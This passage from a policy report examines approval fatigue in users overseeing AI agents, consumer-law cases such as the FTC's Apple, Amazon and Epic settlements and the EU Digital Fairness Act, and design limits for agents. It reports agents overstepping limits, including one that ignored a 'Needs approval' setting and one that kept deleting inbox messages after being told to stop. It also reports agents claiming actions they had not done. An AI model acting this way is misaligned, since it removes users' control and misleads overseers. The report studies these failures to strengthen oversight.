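Another remedy is to make the user verify a consequential action explicitly, perhaps by choosing between options. The woman might see two scarves with their prices and have to pick one. She couldn't do this with the same small movement each time, so the response would be less likely to become a habit. But having to choose between harmless alternatives at every routine step would be exhausting.

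The table lists the remedies that affect the moment of review, with the closest evidence for each.

| Remedy | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the proposal | Reduced overreliance on AI advice; not an agent experiment |
| Delays, or advice only on request | Reduced overreliance on AI advice; not an agent experiment |
| Questions at high-stakes moments | Mitchell and colleagues report no results with agents |
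| Explicit verification of consequential actions | Tested with agents as ordinary approval prompts, which users often approve wrongly |
| Grouping related actions | Indirect, from how users treat agents' plans and finished code |
| Automated checks before the user looks | Tested with agents; better than tired users, but weak on vague requests |
| Interfaces that direct attention | Tested with agents by Hossain and colleagues; the gain from arranging the facts is uncertain |

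Directing users' attention can backfire. According to Hossain and colleagues, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that an interface that helped people spot an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence. Users who feel they have checked properly have less reason to look again.

Mitchell and colleagues don't expect any single remedy to be enough, and several of their proposals are for employers. An employer could schedule breaks, move people between tasks, have them practise their work without AI, and stop rewarding them for sheer output. It could also watch for signs that reviewers have stopped reading, such as shorter review times with no change in approvals. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. An employee who knows she is being timed could leave the approval prompt open without reading it.

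Vance's experiments offer some support for breaks. In the field experiment, the odds that a student would reject a risky app were about twice as high after at least a day without warnings, though the estimate is imprecise. A person using an agent at home has no employer to arrange breaks, but the agent could hold its less urgent requests until the next morning.

### When friction becomes routine

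Users can get used to friction just as they get used to prompts. Even the warnings that kept changing lost some of their effect within three weeks. Users saw fewer than five of those warnings a day, whereas a developer might see that many approval prompts in ten minutes.

People who are used to a prompt can also miss a change in what it says. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. This is a serious problem for approval cards, which keep the same layout while the one line that matters changes.

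Akhawe and Felt saw a similar pattern in everyday browsing. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of SSL error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for the rarer expired-certificate error. They also clicked through the common one faster. The two types of error differed in other ways, but Akhawe and Felt think the pattern is consistent with fatigue and advise designers to limit how many warnings people see.

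An extra prompt, even one added as a precaution and answered in a second, therefore leaves the user less attentive to the next one. As a rough guide, the formula from the app experiment implies that a user with a 75% chance of stopping a harmful action would have about a 70% chance if she first saw ten more routine prompts. The exact figures would be different for agents. Extra prompts are worthwhile only if they prevent more harm than they cause the user to miss elsewhere.

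By the same formula, a student who had seen 35 fixed warnings would reject about 76% of risky apps. Students whose warnings kept changing rejected the same share at the end of the experiment, after about 71 warnings. If the number of warnings causes the decline, rather than just the passage of time, halving the number of prompts would help about as much as constantly redesigning them, and it would annoy people less.

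There is little evidence on how these designs perform beyond a single session. The browser data come from everyday use, but Akhawe and Felt couldn't track how individual users changed. Hossain's participants used their interface for about 20 minutes. Vance's three-week experiment is much more informative about lasting effects, although it tested only a change of appearance and didn't involve agents. A consequence statement might hold attention longer because it gives people something new to read each time, or they might learn to skip it as they skip the rest of the card.

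Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many mistakes. Someone might use one company's agent for email, another's for shopping and a third's at work. Even if each company kept its own prompts rare, she could still get far more than she can read, because no company knows how many prompts she has already answered that day.

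## When habit-forming design breaks the law

US federal law has no general rule against habit-forming products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices, and it has used both powers against designs that made spending too easy. Several of those designs resemble features that AI agents now have.

### Deception and unfairness

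Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that is likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting comes close to being deceptive. A reasonable user would expect a setting with that name to make the agent ask first, but in Michael and Roesner's tests the agent created an email draft without asking. An unsent draft probably isn't important enough to make the setting deceptive, though a payment would be. An accurate approval card doesn't become deceptive just because the user has stopped reading it.

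Unfairness has a stricter test, which Congress wrote into law in 1994. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury" to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

Injury usually means lost money, and small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional harm ordinarily doesn't count. Whether people could have avoided the injury depends on whether they had reason to expect it and a way to prevent it. According to the same statement, the FTC targets conduct that creates or exploits "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking".

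Suppose an agent proposes a $60 leaving present that the group had rejected, and the woman who set the task presses "Allow" without reading the card, so the agent buys it. If a million users lose money this way, the injury is clearly substantial. But the card named the gift, so the company would reply that she could have avoided the loss by reading it. The FTC might answer that she had learned not to read the cards after approving hundreds of harmless ones, and that this habit is a kind of obstacle. That argument seems plausible but untested, and a court might hesitate to accept it when attentive users avoid the same loss.

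### Four cases about easy payments

The FTC's past cases show more clearly how broadly the two tests apply. The table lists four that involve something similar to an agent's permissions.

| Case | Money | Ordered change | Closest feature of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2014 | At least $32.5 million in refunds | Express, informed consent before charging; customers can withdraw consent to future charges | A standing permission |
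| Amazon's in-app charges, 2016 | Refunds offered on more than $70 million of charges | None, because the judge refused to restrict future conduct | Auto-approve for small purchases |
| Epic Games, 2022 | $245 million in refunds | No charges without affirmative consent; no locking out customers who dispute a charge | One-press approval |
| Amazon Prime, 2025 | $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty | A clear button for declining, clear terms, easy cancellation | A setting that is easier to turn on than off |

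When a parent entered a password to approve a child's in-app purchase, Apple let the child keep buying for 15 minutes without it. The FTC alleged that Apple hadn't told parents about this window. One woman reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called Tap Pet Hotel. Parents who thought they were approving a single purchase had in effect granted a standing permission.

The settlement still let Apple obtain standing consent to future charges, as long as customers knew what they were agreeing to and could withdraw at any time. Most "Always allow" buttons would do well by that standard, since the label tells the user roughly what she is granting. Claude Cowork's permission to delete files in a folder would do badly, since Michael and Roesner found that users couldn't revoke it within the app. But the order bound only Apple and covered only charges.

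One commissioner, Joshua Wright, dissented. He argued that many customers benefited from not having to retype their password and that only a tiny share of Apple's users had complained, so the FTC hadn't shown that the harm outweighed the benefit. His argument carries over to approval prompts. Dropping a prompt benefits users overall when

t × v > q × r × L

Here t is the time a prompt takes, v is the value of that time, q is the share of purchases that are unwanted, r is the share of those that the prompt would stop, and L is the loss from each unwanted purchase. Suppose a prompt takes five seconds, time is worth $20 an hour, and an unwanted purchase costs $60. If users stop every unwanted purchase, dropping the prompt is worthwhile when fewer than about one purchase in 2,160 is unwanted. If they stop only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command, dropping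 it is worthwhile when fewer than about one in 290 is unwanted.

So the more users ignore prompts, the easier it is for a company to defend removing them, even if its own design led users to ignore them. But a regulator can also compare the design with less burdensome fixes. The commissioners in the majority pointed out that Apple could have kept its window and told parents about it, with almost no burden on customers.

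When Amazon introduced in-app purchases in its app store in November 2011, children could make them without a password. A few months later, Amazon began to require a password for single charges above $20, but a child could still run up any number of smaller ones. One mother reported $358.42 in unauthorised charges. An agent with a spending limit on each purchase has the same weakness, unless the user can also limit the total.

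Apple and Epic settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory against them. Amazon fought its case, and in April 2016 Judge John Coughenour ruled that it had acted unfairly. He didn't think customers could reasonably avoid charges they had no reason to expect from apps labelled free, and he counted the time they spent seeking refunds as part of the injury. Internal messages helped the FTC, including one in which an Amazon employee described the situation as a "near house on fire".

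The ruling would help a user who didn't know her agent could spend money. It would help her much less if she had set the spending limit herself and then stopped checking, because she would have known that charges were possible.

In Epic Games' *Fortnite*, players could buy costumes and other items with one button press. The FTC alleged that the button layout was inconsistent and confusing, so that players could be charged while waking the game from sleep, waiting for a screen to load, or trying to preview an item. Epic had received more than a million complaints about wrongful charges. It also locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card companies.

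This is the closest of the four cases to pressing "Allow" by reflex, because the players did press the button. The FTC objected that the press didn't show that they meant to buy. An agent that put "Allow" where the user was used to finding "Open draft" could easily draw a similar complaint. The case is different when an approval card's buttons never move, because the user knows what the button does, although she may have stopped checking what she is allowing.

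**Amazon Prime.** The FTC sued Amazon again in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made cancelling unnecessarily hard. Signing up could take one or two clicks, while cancelling took six across four pages. Staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Amazon settled during the trial in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. Among other changes, it had to stop using a button that described declining Prime as refusing free shipping.

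Some ChatGPT approval cards let a user allow an action and turn on automatic approval of low-risk actions with the same press. If turning that setting off required a long search through menus, the gap between how easy it is to turn on and how hard it is to turn off would resemble the one in the Prime case. But the statute the FTC relied on most in that case covers subscriptions and similar offers in which silence counts as agreement, and a permission to send email isn't such an offer.

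Each case depended on charges that customers hadn't knowingly agreed to pay. The FTC didn't need to show that anyone had formed a habit, and a company can't assume that a habit would make such charges lawful.

### The FTC's current position

The FTC tried to make part of this a general rule with its "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024, which would have required companies to make a subscription as easy to cancel as it was to start. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs and alternatives. The court didn't reject the idea itself, and the FTC has since taken first steps towards a new rule. Even the old rule would have applied only to an agent's subscription fee, not to its permissions.

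The FTC therefore still relies on its general powers and on older, narrower laws. A first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices usually carries no civil penalty, though the company may have to give refunds. The FTC could obtain $1 billion in penalties over Prime because it also sued under the subscription statute. An agent that sent a confidential file to a stranger might cause real harm without there being any lost payment to refund.

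In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The inquiry had reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). None of the reported topics is about users approving out of habit, though investigators could look at approval prompts because they are a safeguard. The FTC hasn't announced any findings. A separate FTC inquiry, opened in September 2025, asked seven companies about companion chatbots, focusing mostly on children and teenagers.

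### The United Kingdom

The Competition and Markets Authority has come closer than the FTC to describing the problem. Its March 2026 research paper warns that sustained delegation may leave people less able to notice errors, but the paper doesn't create any duties.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains to businesses how existing consumer law applies to these agents. A company is responsible for what its agent does, as it would be for an employee's actions, even if another firm built the agent. It must test and monitor the agent, and correct it quickly when it goes wrong. A firm that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to impose these fines without going to court.

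The guidance also calls for "a human in the loop, actively checking" the agent's decisions, meaning someone who works for the business. If an agent handles refund requests, for example, someone with suitable experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers. This is better than relying on each customer to check, because an employer can train the reviewer and set aside time for the work. But the reviewer may get tired too, and Green would want the company to show that the checking works.

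In one CMA example that applies well to personal agents, a business uses an agent to find customers the cheapest deal. The CMA expects the business to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranked the results, and any links with suppliers. If the agent buying the leaving present had searched only shops that pay a commission, its maker would have to make that clear. The woman would then have a fair chance of noticing the problem if she read the disclosure.

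UK law on unfair practices generally applies where a practice would lead an average consumer to make a decision about a purchase or contract that she wouldn't otherwise have made. Approving an expensive hotel booking is plainly such a decision, but letting an agent send a reply to the wrong Sam isn't, so the law doesn't cover all the unnoticed errors discussed in the research paper.

### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

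On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would deal with agents directly. It would replace the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and carry over its main rules. The Commission explains that the directive came before the "data and attention economy" and leaves gaps. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

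#### Manipulative interfaces

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. Article 10 would ban companies from designing or running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similarly worded ban, but as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, that ban covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer law already governs. The new ban would cover any company that deals with consumers through an online interface, including makers of AI agents.

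The proposal also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the list has 62 items, ten of them dark patterns. The dark patterns include creating a false impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. The Commission could add more dark patterns without a full new law.

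An approval card with a large "Allow" button and a barely visible "Refuse" button could break the last of these rules, but a plain card with two equal buttons wouldn't, however many times the user had seen it. The general ban might cover more designs because it depends on how a design is likely to affect people, and the company could not defend itself just by showing that everything on the card was true.

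The ban's reach depends partly on what counts as a consumer's economic behaviour. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft explicitly counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind the law protects. So if a manipulative design led the woman to keep handing over her inbox, a regulator might not have to find an unwanted purchase. It would still have to show that the design was manipulative, which would be hard if the design were merely convenient.

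The proposal also rewords the test for vulnerable consumers to include people in circumstances grave enough to impair their judgement. Fatigue after fifty approval cards is probably too ordinary to qualify.

#### Addictive features

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes two recent Commission proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let consumers switch addictive features off. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, welcomes this requirement and gives autoplay and infinite scrolling as examples of such features in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026).

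It would do little about habitual approval. Autoplay and infinite scrolling keep people using a product for longer, whereas an easy approval card lets them leave sooner. An agent's proactive suggestions are more like those features, since notifications can bring someone back to the app several times a day. Users who turned the suggestions off would see fewer finished jobs waiting for a quick "Allow". But they would also have to notice that the suggestions were affecting how they checked the agent's work, which is hard to do.

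#### Agents that make contracts

The rules on agents, in Articles 26 and 27, apply to an "automated system", meaning software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, points out that this covers much more than chatbots, including software that reorders household supplies unprompted. Dolejš reports that an agent remains covered even if its user approves every purchase.

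When a consumer first uses such an agent, she would have to choose between three settings. She can confirm every contract, confirm only some based on criteria she sets, such as a maximum price, or confirm none. She can change her choice at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must give her the main facts about the contract, including the price and who is selling.

Requiring a choice removes the default effect at the start, because nobody ends up on a default without having considered the question. But the user has to choose before she has tried the agent, whereas the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports asking her after a few weeks of use. The proposal already takes a similar approach to free trials of subscriptions. Busch explains that the company would have to remind the customer when a trial ended, and a paid contract would begin only if she expressly confirmed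 it then. An agent's autonomy setting could work the same way.

The three settings also leave out the newest kind of review, in which a model checks a purchase in the user's place. Since the user hasn't confirmed the purchase, a company would presumably have to include automated review under partial or no confirmation. A consumer who chooses "confirm none" might then get an agent with a good reviewer or an agent with no reviewer.

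If the agent's maker is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the user to confirm, regardless of what she has chosen. Legal 500 describes this rule as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. An agent funded by commissions would have to ask before each purchase, while one funded by subscriptions could buy on its own.

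This addresses the CMA's worry about unfaithful agents better than anything else in these laws, and it gives companies a financial reason to avoid conflicts of interest. But the protection again depends on the user's attention, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions referred to them. A card about a commission may work better if the user seldom sees cards, but an agent whose maker takes commissions from most shops would show such cards constantly.

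Article 29 could matter more for scrutiny than the articles on agents. It would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. If a company offered all three settings but made confirming so tedious that nearly everyone gave it up, a regulator could argue that the company had used approval fatigue to make the choice meaningless. The case would be difficult because ordinary prompts are also tedious, and the regulator would need evidence that a less tiring design was available.

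The agent rules also cover only contracts. They would apply to the purchase of the leaving present, but not to the email accidentally sent to the colleague who is leaving or to a coding agent's deletion of shared branches. Article 26 does not cover financial services, even though a mistaken transfer could cost a user far more than a mistaken present.

#### Objections to the proposal

Technology companies opposed the Digital Fairness Act before the Commission had published it. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, a commentary from the European Policy Centre think tank, reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing EU law already covers the harms. That is partly true of dark patterns on platforms but much less true of agents, since, as Busch notes, neither the DSA nor the EU's AI Act regulates AI shopping agents. Busch isn't a detached judge of this gap, since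 the Commission's impact assessment drew on his work, according to Dolejš.

Sibony and colleagues support much of the proposal but think the Commission's power to update the blacklist is too narrow, because it covers only digital practices while the law also applies offline. They leave open whether the proposal will protect people well when AI agents are involved. The bigger difficulty for companies may be the 12 months allowed, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that could require redesigned interfaces across the consumer internet.

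Domínguez de Olazábal credits the Commission with years of serious work on the proposal but objects that it leaves too much to users. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, similarly warns that one of the proposal's rules could become the new cookie banner. The same could happen to the agent rules. A user who has to pick an autonomy setting before she can use her agent may press whichever button gets her to the next screen, and the company will then have a record of her express choice.

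At present the Commission can coordinate consumer cases across countries but can't directly enforce the rules, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). A companion proposal would let it investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

### Addictive-design cases under existing EU law

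The Commission has used the Digital Services Act against designs it considers addictive. In 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and that August the Commission made the promise legally binding. In May 2024 it also opened a case that covers possible addictive effects of Facebook and Instagram, particularly on children.

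In a larger case, the Commission reached the preliminary view in February 2026 that TikTok's main app breached the DSA because infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations made it addictive. TikTok has the right to contest this view.

The Commission's reasoning closely resembles habit psychology, which is unusual. It argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode" and weakens their self-control. It also criticised TikTok's screen-time reminders because they were easy to dismiss and added little friction. If that reasoning is upheld, a company might not be able to rely on a safeguard that its own design teaches people to dismiss.

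There are two obstacles to applying the law to agents. First, the relevant duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, which must assess and reduce certain serious risks, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. An agent that works in someone's inbox may not count as such a service. Second, the harm in the TikTok case is compulsive use. A user who approves forty emails in two minutes and then stops using the agent hasn't suffered that harm, even if one of the emails contained a mistake.

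### The AI Act's duty about automation bias

Only the EU's AI Act directly addresses the overseer's state of mind. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. An agent that answers someone's private email or buys a present normally isn't one, and a person using an agent purely for private purposes isn't a "deployer" with duties under the Act. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The requirement is also modest, because someone who knows about automation bias can still miss a fault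 in the output.

### A poor fit for lost attention

Most of these rules protect a person's money and consent. They work well when an agent's maker hides a permission, takes an undisclosed commission or makes a setting hard to reverse. They are much harder to apply when the user has stopped reading accurate approval cards, because she still received the information and pressed the button.

That limit makes sense because if regulators treated every reduction in attention as an injury, they would have to object to direct debits and automatic software updates, which people use so that they can stop thinking about them. A lawful case would have to show some further harm that the maker could have prevented without unreasonably burdening everyone else.

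Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for an agent's actions, but on grounds other than habit-forming design. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, which can shop on Amazon for its users. Legal 500 reports that a US appeals court lifted an early order against Perplexity in August 2026, having found, on the evidence so far, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The case is about computer access law, so it doesn't settle who pays for a bad purchase. Still, treating the agent's act as the user's could leave the user with the blame that Passi and Singh warn about. The EU proposal would limit this by making clear that consumers keep their legal rights even when an agent buys with full autonomy.

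No regulator appears to have acted against an agent product for weakening its users' scrutiny. If one does, the company's own records could be the strongest evidence, as Amazon's internal messages were in 2016. Agent makers can plant dangerous commands and measure how many their users refuse. If a company knew that its users refused about one in seven and still told customers that approval prompts kept them safe, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case.

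## Design limits for agent products

An agent's maker can obey every consumer law and still make its users less attentive. The evidence on habits, defaults and prompts suggests five limits a maker could put on its own product. Some products already follow parts of these limits, but nobody appears to have tested all five together.

### Asking only about costly or irreversible actions

Each routine prompt leaves users less attentive to the next one, so an agent should ask only when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. Several official bodies give similar advice. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible (such as payments and sent messages) or unusual (such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal). In an example from the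 CMA, a personal shopping agent must get confirmation for high-risk actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from national cyber security agencies, calls for human approval "where the cost of error is high", according to Cybersecurity Dive. CyberScoop reports that the agencies want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions qualify.

Dayos, a software company that IMDA uses as a case study, sorted its internal IT requests by scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case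 study reports how much money Dayos saved but no error rates, so it is evidence that a company can sort requests this way, but it doesn't establish that the result is safe.

Whether an action is reversible depends partly on the user. If the agent archives the wrong email, she can restore it in a second, but only if she notices it's missing. Actions that run without an approval prompt therefore need a short summary she can check later.

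This limit will let small mistakes through, and users may mind those more than extra prompts. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) had 73 experienced users read descriptions of ways an agent might fail and rate their severity from 1 to 5. They rated needless requests for permission 1.9, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. But each rating concerned a single incident, so it would not capture the main harm of a needless prompt, which is that it makes people read later prompts less carefully.

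### Standing permissions that are narrow and expire

A user who presses "Always allow" may forget about it for years. Phones had the same problem with apps. Android 11 added a feature that removes permissions, such as access to the camera, contacts and location, from apps the user hasn't opened for at least three months, as 9to5Google explains. Google announced in 2021 that it would extend the feature to phones running Android 6 to 10. TechRadar's *Millions of older Android phones will soon get a crucial privacy upgrade* estimated that this could affect up to two billion devices.

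The feature inconveniences users only slightly. They have to grant the permissions again if they go back to the app, according to Android Central's *Google's permissions auto-reset feature is coming to older Android phones*. They can also turn the feature off for particular apps (Android Developers Blog, 2021). An app can ask them to do so, which is a weakness, as PhoneArena's *Google releases the auto-permission reset feature to older phones* reports. The two billion figure is the number of devices the feature could reach and doesn't measure how much harm it prevented.

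A similar rule for agents would remove a connection to a shop that the woman last used at Christmas. It wouldn't affect her "Always allow" for email, which the agent uses every morning and which could do far more damage. That permission needs to expire on a set date even if the agent is still using it. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's authority to a set time or session, and to the minimum it needs.

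CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, follows this advice in part. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. It seems odd for the riskier permission to last longer, though approving one command is much narrower than approving all edits. CodeBuddy can ask again if a new command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious.

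Short expiry dates create more prompts. Someone with 12 standing permissions would get about one renewal a week if each lasted 90 days, but 12 a week if each lasted seven days, and she would soon approve those without reading them too. The longer period seems better for most permissions. The renewal card could list what the agent had done with the permission, including how many people it wrote to and which of them were new.

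A narrow permission limits the damage an agent can do before the permission is next renewed. If the woman allows replies only to people already in a conversation, the agent has to ask her before it adds the wrong Sam, whereas permission to "send email" would let it do so without asking.

### When users wrote the rules themselves

Yan's August 2026 study tested whether people set good limits when they can do it in plain language before the agent starts work. Besides the participants who approved every action and those who had help from a model, a third group of 35 set their own rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They then supervised the same simulated day as the others, with its seven overreaching actions.

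| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who reviewed every action by hand (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule-setters saw fewer prompts, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time.

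The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is less clear why these participants approved so much. They allowed 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% for people who handled every approval by hand. Part of the gap may exist because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't get a prompt, but that can't explain all of it. For a $25 airport lounge pass, 31 of the 35 saw a prompt and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 32% of those who handled every approval by hand. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the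 risk, though the study didn't test this.

Every attempt to read private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything the errands required, but only ten participants chose it. The others didn't know what the agent would try, so it was reasonable to keep the decision open. "Never" rules for other kinds of action were sometimes too broad, and across the group they blocked 11 actions that the errands required.

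In a real product, software would also have to work out which rule applies to each tool, and it can get this wrong. Yan tested such software separately. When a rule prohibited a category of action, the software failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

The study was small and used a fictional day. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to the group that set rules instead of at random, although the result was similar among the people who were randomly assigned. The study is still a good reason not to rely on a settings page to protect users. Yan suggests that the agent could propose narrower rules based on what the user repeatedly approves, such as allowing emails to one person. The user should have to confirm each rule, since she may have been approving those emails without reading them.

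### No pressure towards auto-approve

An agent's maker shouldn't reward users for turning off prompts, repeatedly ask them to, or preselect the button that does it. Suppose the woman's agent congratulated her on a week without interruptions, or offered auto-approve after every tenth card. She might accept auto-approve just to stop the offers, and the maker would then count her as someone who wanted less checking.

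The evidence here is indirect. Many people keep a default, so a preselected button would probably sway a lot of them. An agent with a record of its user's habits could also tailor the pressure to her, and the CMA warns that such steering may be harder to notice. Users' satisfaction is a weak safeguard, since Yan's participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least overreach.

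Under this limit, some people who would be better off with fewer prompts might take longer to find the setting. A maker could offer the setting once, in neutral words, with buttons of equal size. The limit should rule out pressure towards having no check at all, but it shouldn't stop a maker from recommending an automated reviewer. A tired user catches very little, so moving her from prompts to a good reviewer may increase the checking that takes place.

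### A stop control that works at once, and undo

Yan recounts how an AI safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Both instructions were just text for the model to interpret, and nothing forced the agent to follow them.

A stop control should work outside the model. When the user presses it, the software should cut off the agent's access to her accounts, cancel any pending actions, and list what the agent has already done. The control should also apply to any other agents that this one has started. IMDA recommends refusing actions by default when the approval system fails or nobody is available to approve them.

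Even an instant stop can't recall an email that has gone out, so some actions need a delay. The agent could hold each routine reply for ten minutes so the user can cancel it. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, with the option to undo them afterwards. "Delete" could also move a message to a bin for 30 days. These measures would slow down email and use some extra storage, and the user would need a way to skip the delay when a reply is urgent.

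Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. *Babysitting AI Agents* covers this problem in more detail than most work on agents. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described at least one failure. They sorted the 6,623 failures in these posts into 23 types. In about 10% of the failures, the agent reported doing something it hadn't done, and in about 12% it departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved.

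Across the 23 types of failure, participants expected the ones they rated as more serious to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, so they don't measure what users miss in practice, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Still, they count against relying on users to spot failures by watching.

Mittal and colleagues make recommendations for each stage of a task:

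- Before the agent starts, it could show how it has interpreted the request and, for important jobs, do a dry run that previews every step.
- While it works, the interface could group its actions under the user's goals instead of listing them in order, so that she can see where the work has drifted.
- Afterwards, she should get evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short replay, and not just the agent's own account.

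For the leaving present, a dry run would show the planned purchase and the email's recipients before the agent bought or sent anything. Mittal and colleagues didn't test these designs. The designs would also give the user more to read, so a maker should keep them for jobs like this one and not use them for routine ones such as password resets.

### Separate consent for spending money

Permission to organise someone's inbox shouldn't include permission to buy things. The FTC's cases against Apple and Amazon were about people who paid for purchases they hadn't knowingly agreed to. An agent should ask separately for permission to spend money and let the user set a limit for each purchase and a weekly limit, since small charges add up.

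The main advantage of a spending cap over a prompt is that it works even when the user isn't paying attention. In Yan's study, between 35% and 61% of people prompted to approve unrequested $12 travel insurance did so, depending on the group. Small extras like this may be the purchases people examine least. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, has its human resources director set a maximum total before its payroll agent runs each month, and secure hardware blocks any payment outside the terms.

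*Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets out what the regulator expects of firms that build or use agents in financial services. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has described good and poor practice.

These limits take some setting up and occasionally block a purchase. For example, if the group raises its budget for the present on the last day, the agent has to wait until the woman raises the cap.

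### How the four positions would respond

The table gives the most likely response of each position to the five limits, judging by its published arguments.

| Limit | Mitchell and colleagues | Anthropic and Cursor | CMA and campaigners | Green, Passi and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about costly or irreversible actions | Accept, but want people to keep practising routine work | Accept | Accept | Accept only with evidence that users catch mistakes |
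| Narrow permissions that expire | Accept | Accept if renewals are rare | Accept | Accept, since it limits damage without relying on attention |
| No pressure towards auto-approve | Accept | Accept, but reject a ban on automated review by default | Accept, and want protective defaults too | Accept, but think it does little by itself |
| Stop control and undo | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept if users can see what the agent is doing |
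| Separate consent for spending | Accept | Accept a cap; resist a prompt for every purchase | Accept | Prefer a cap to a prompt |

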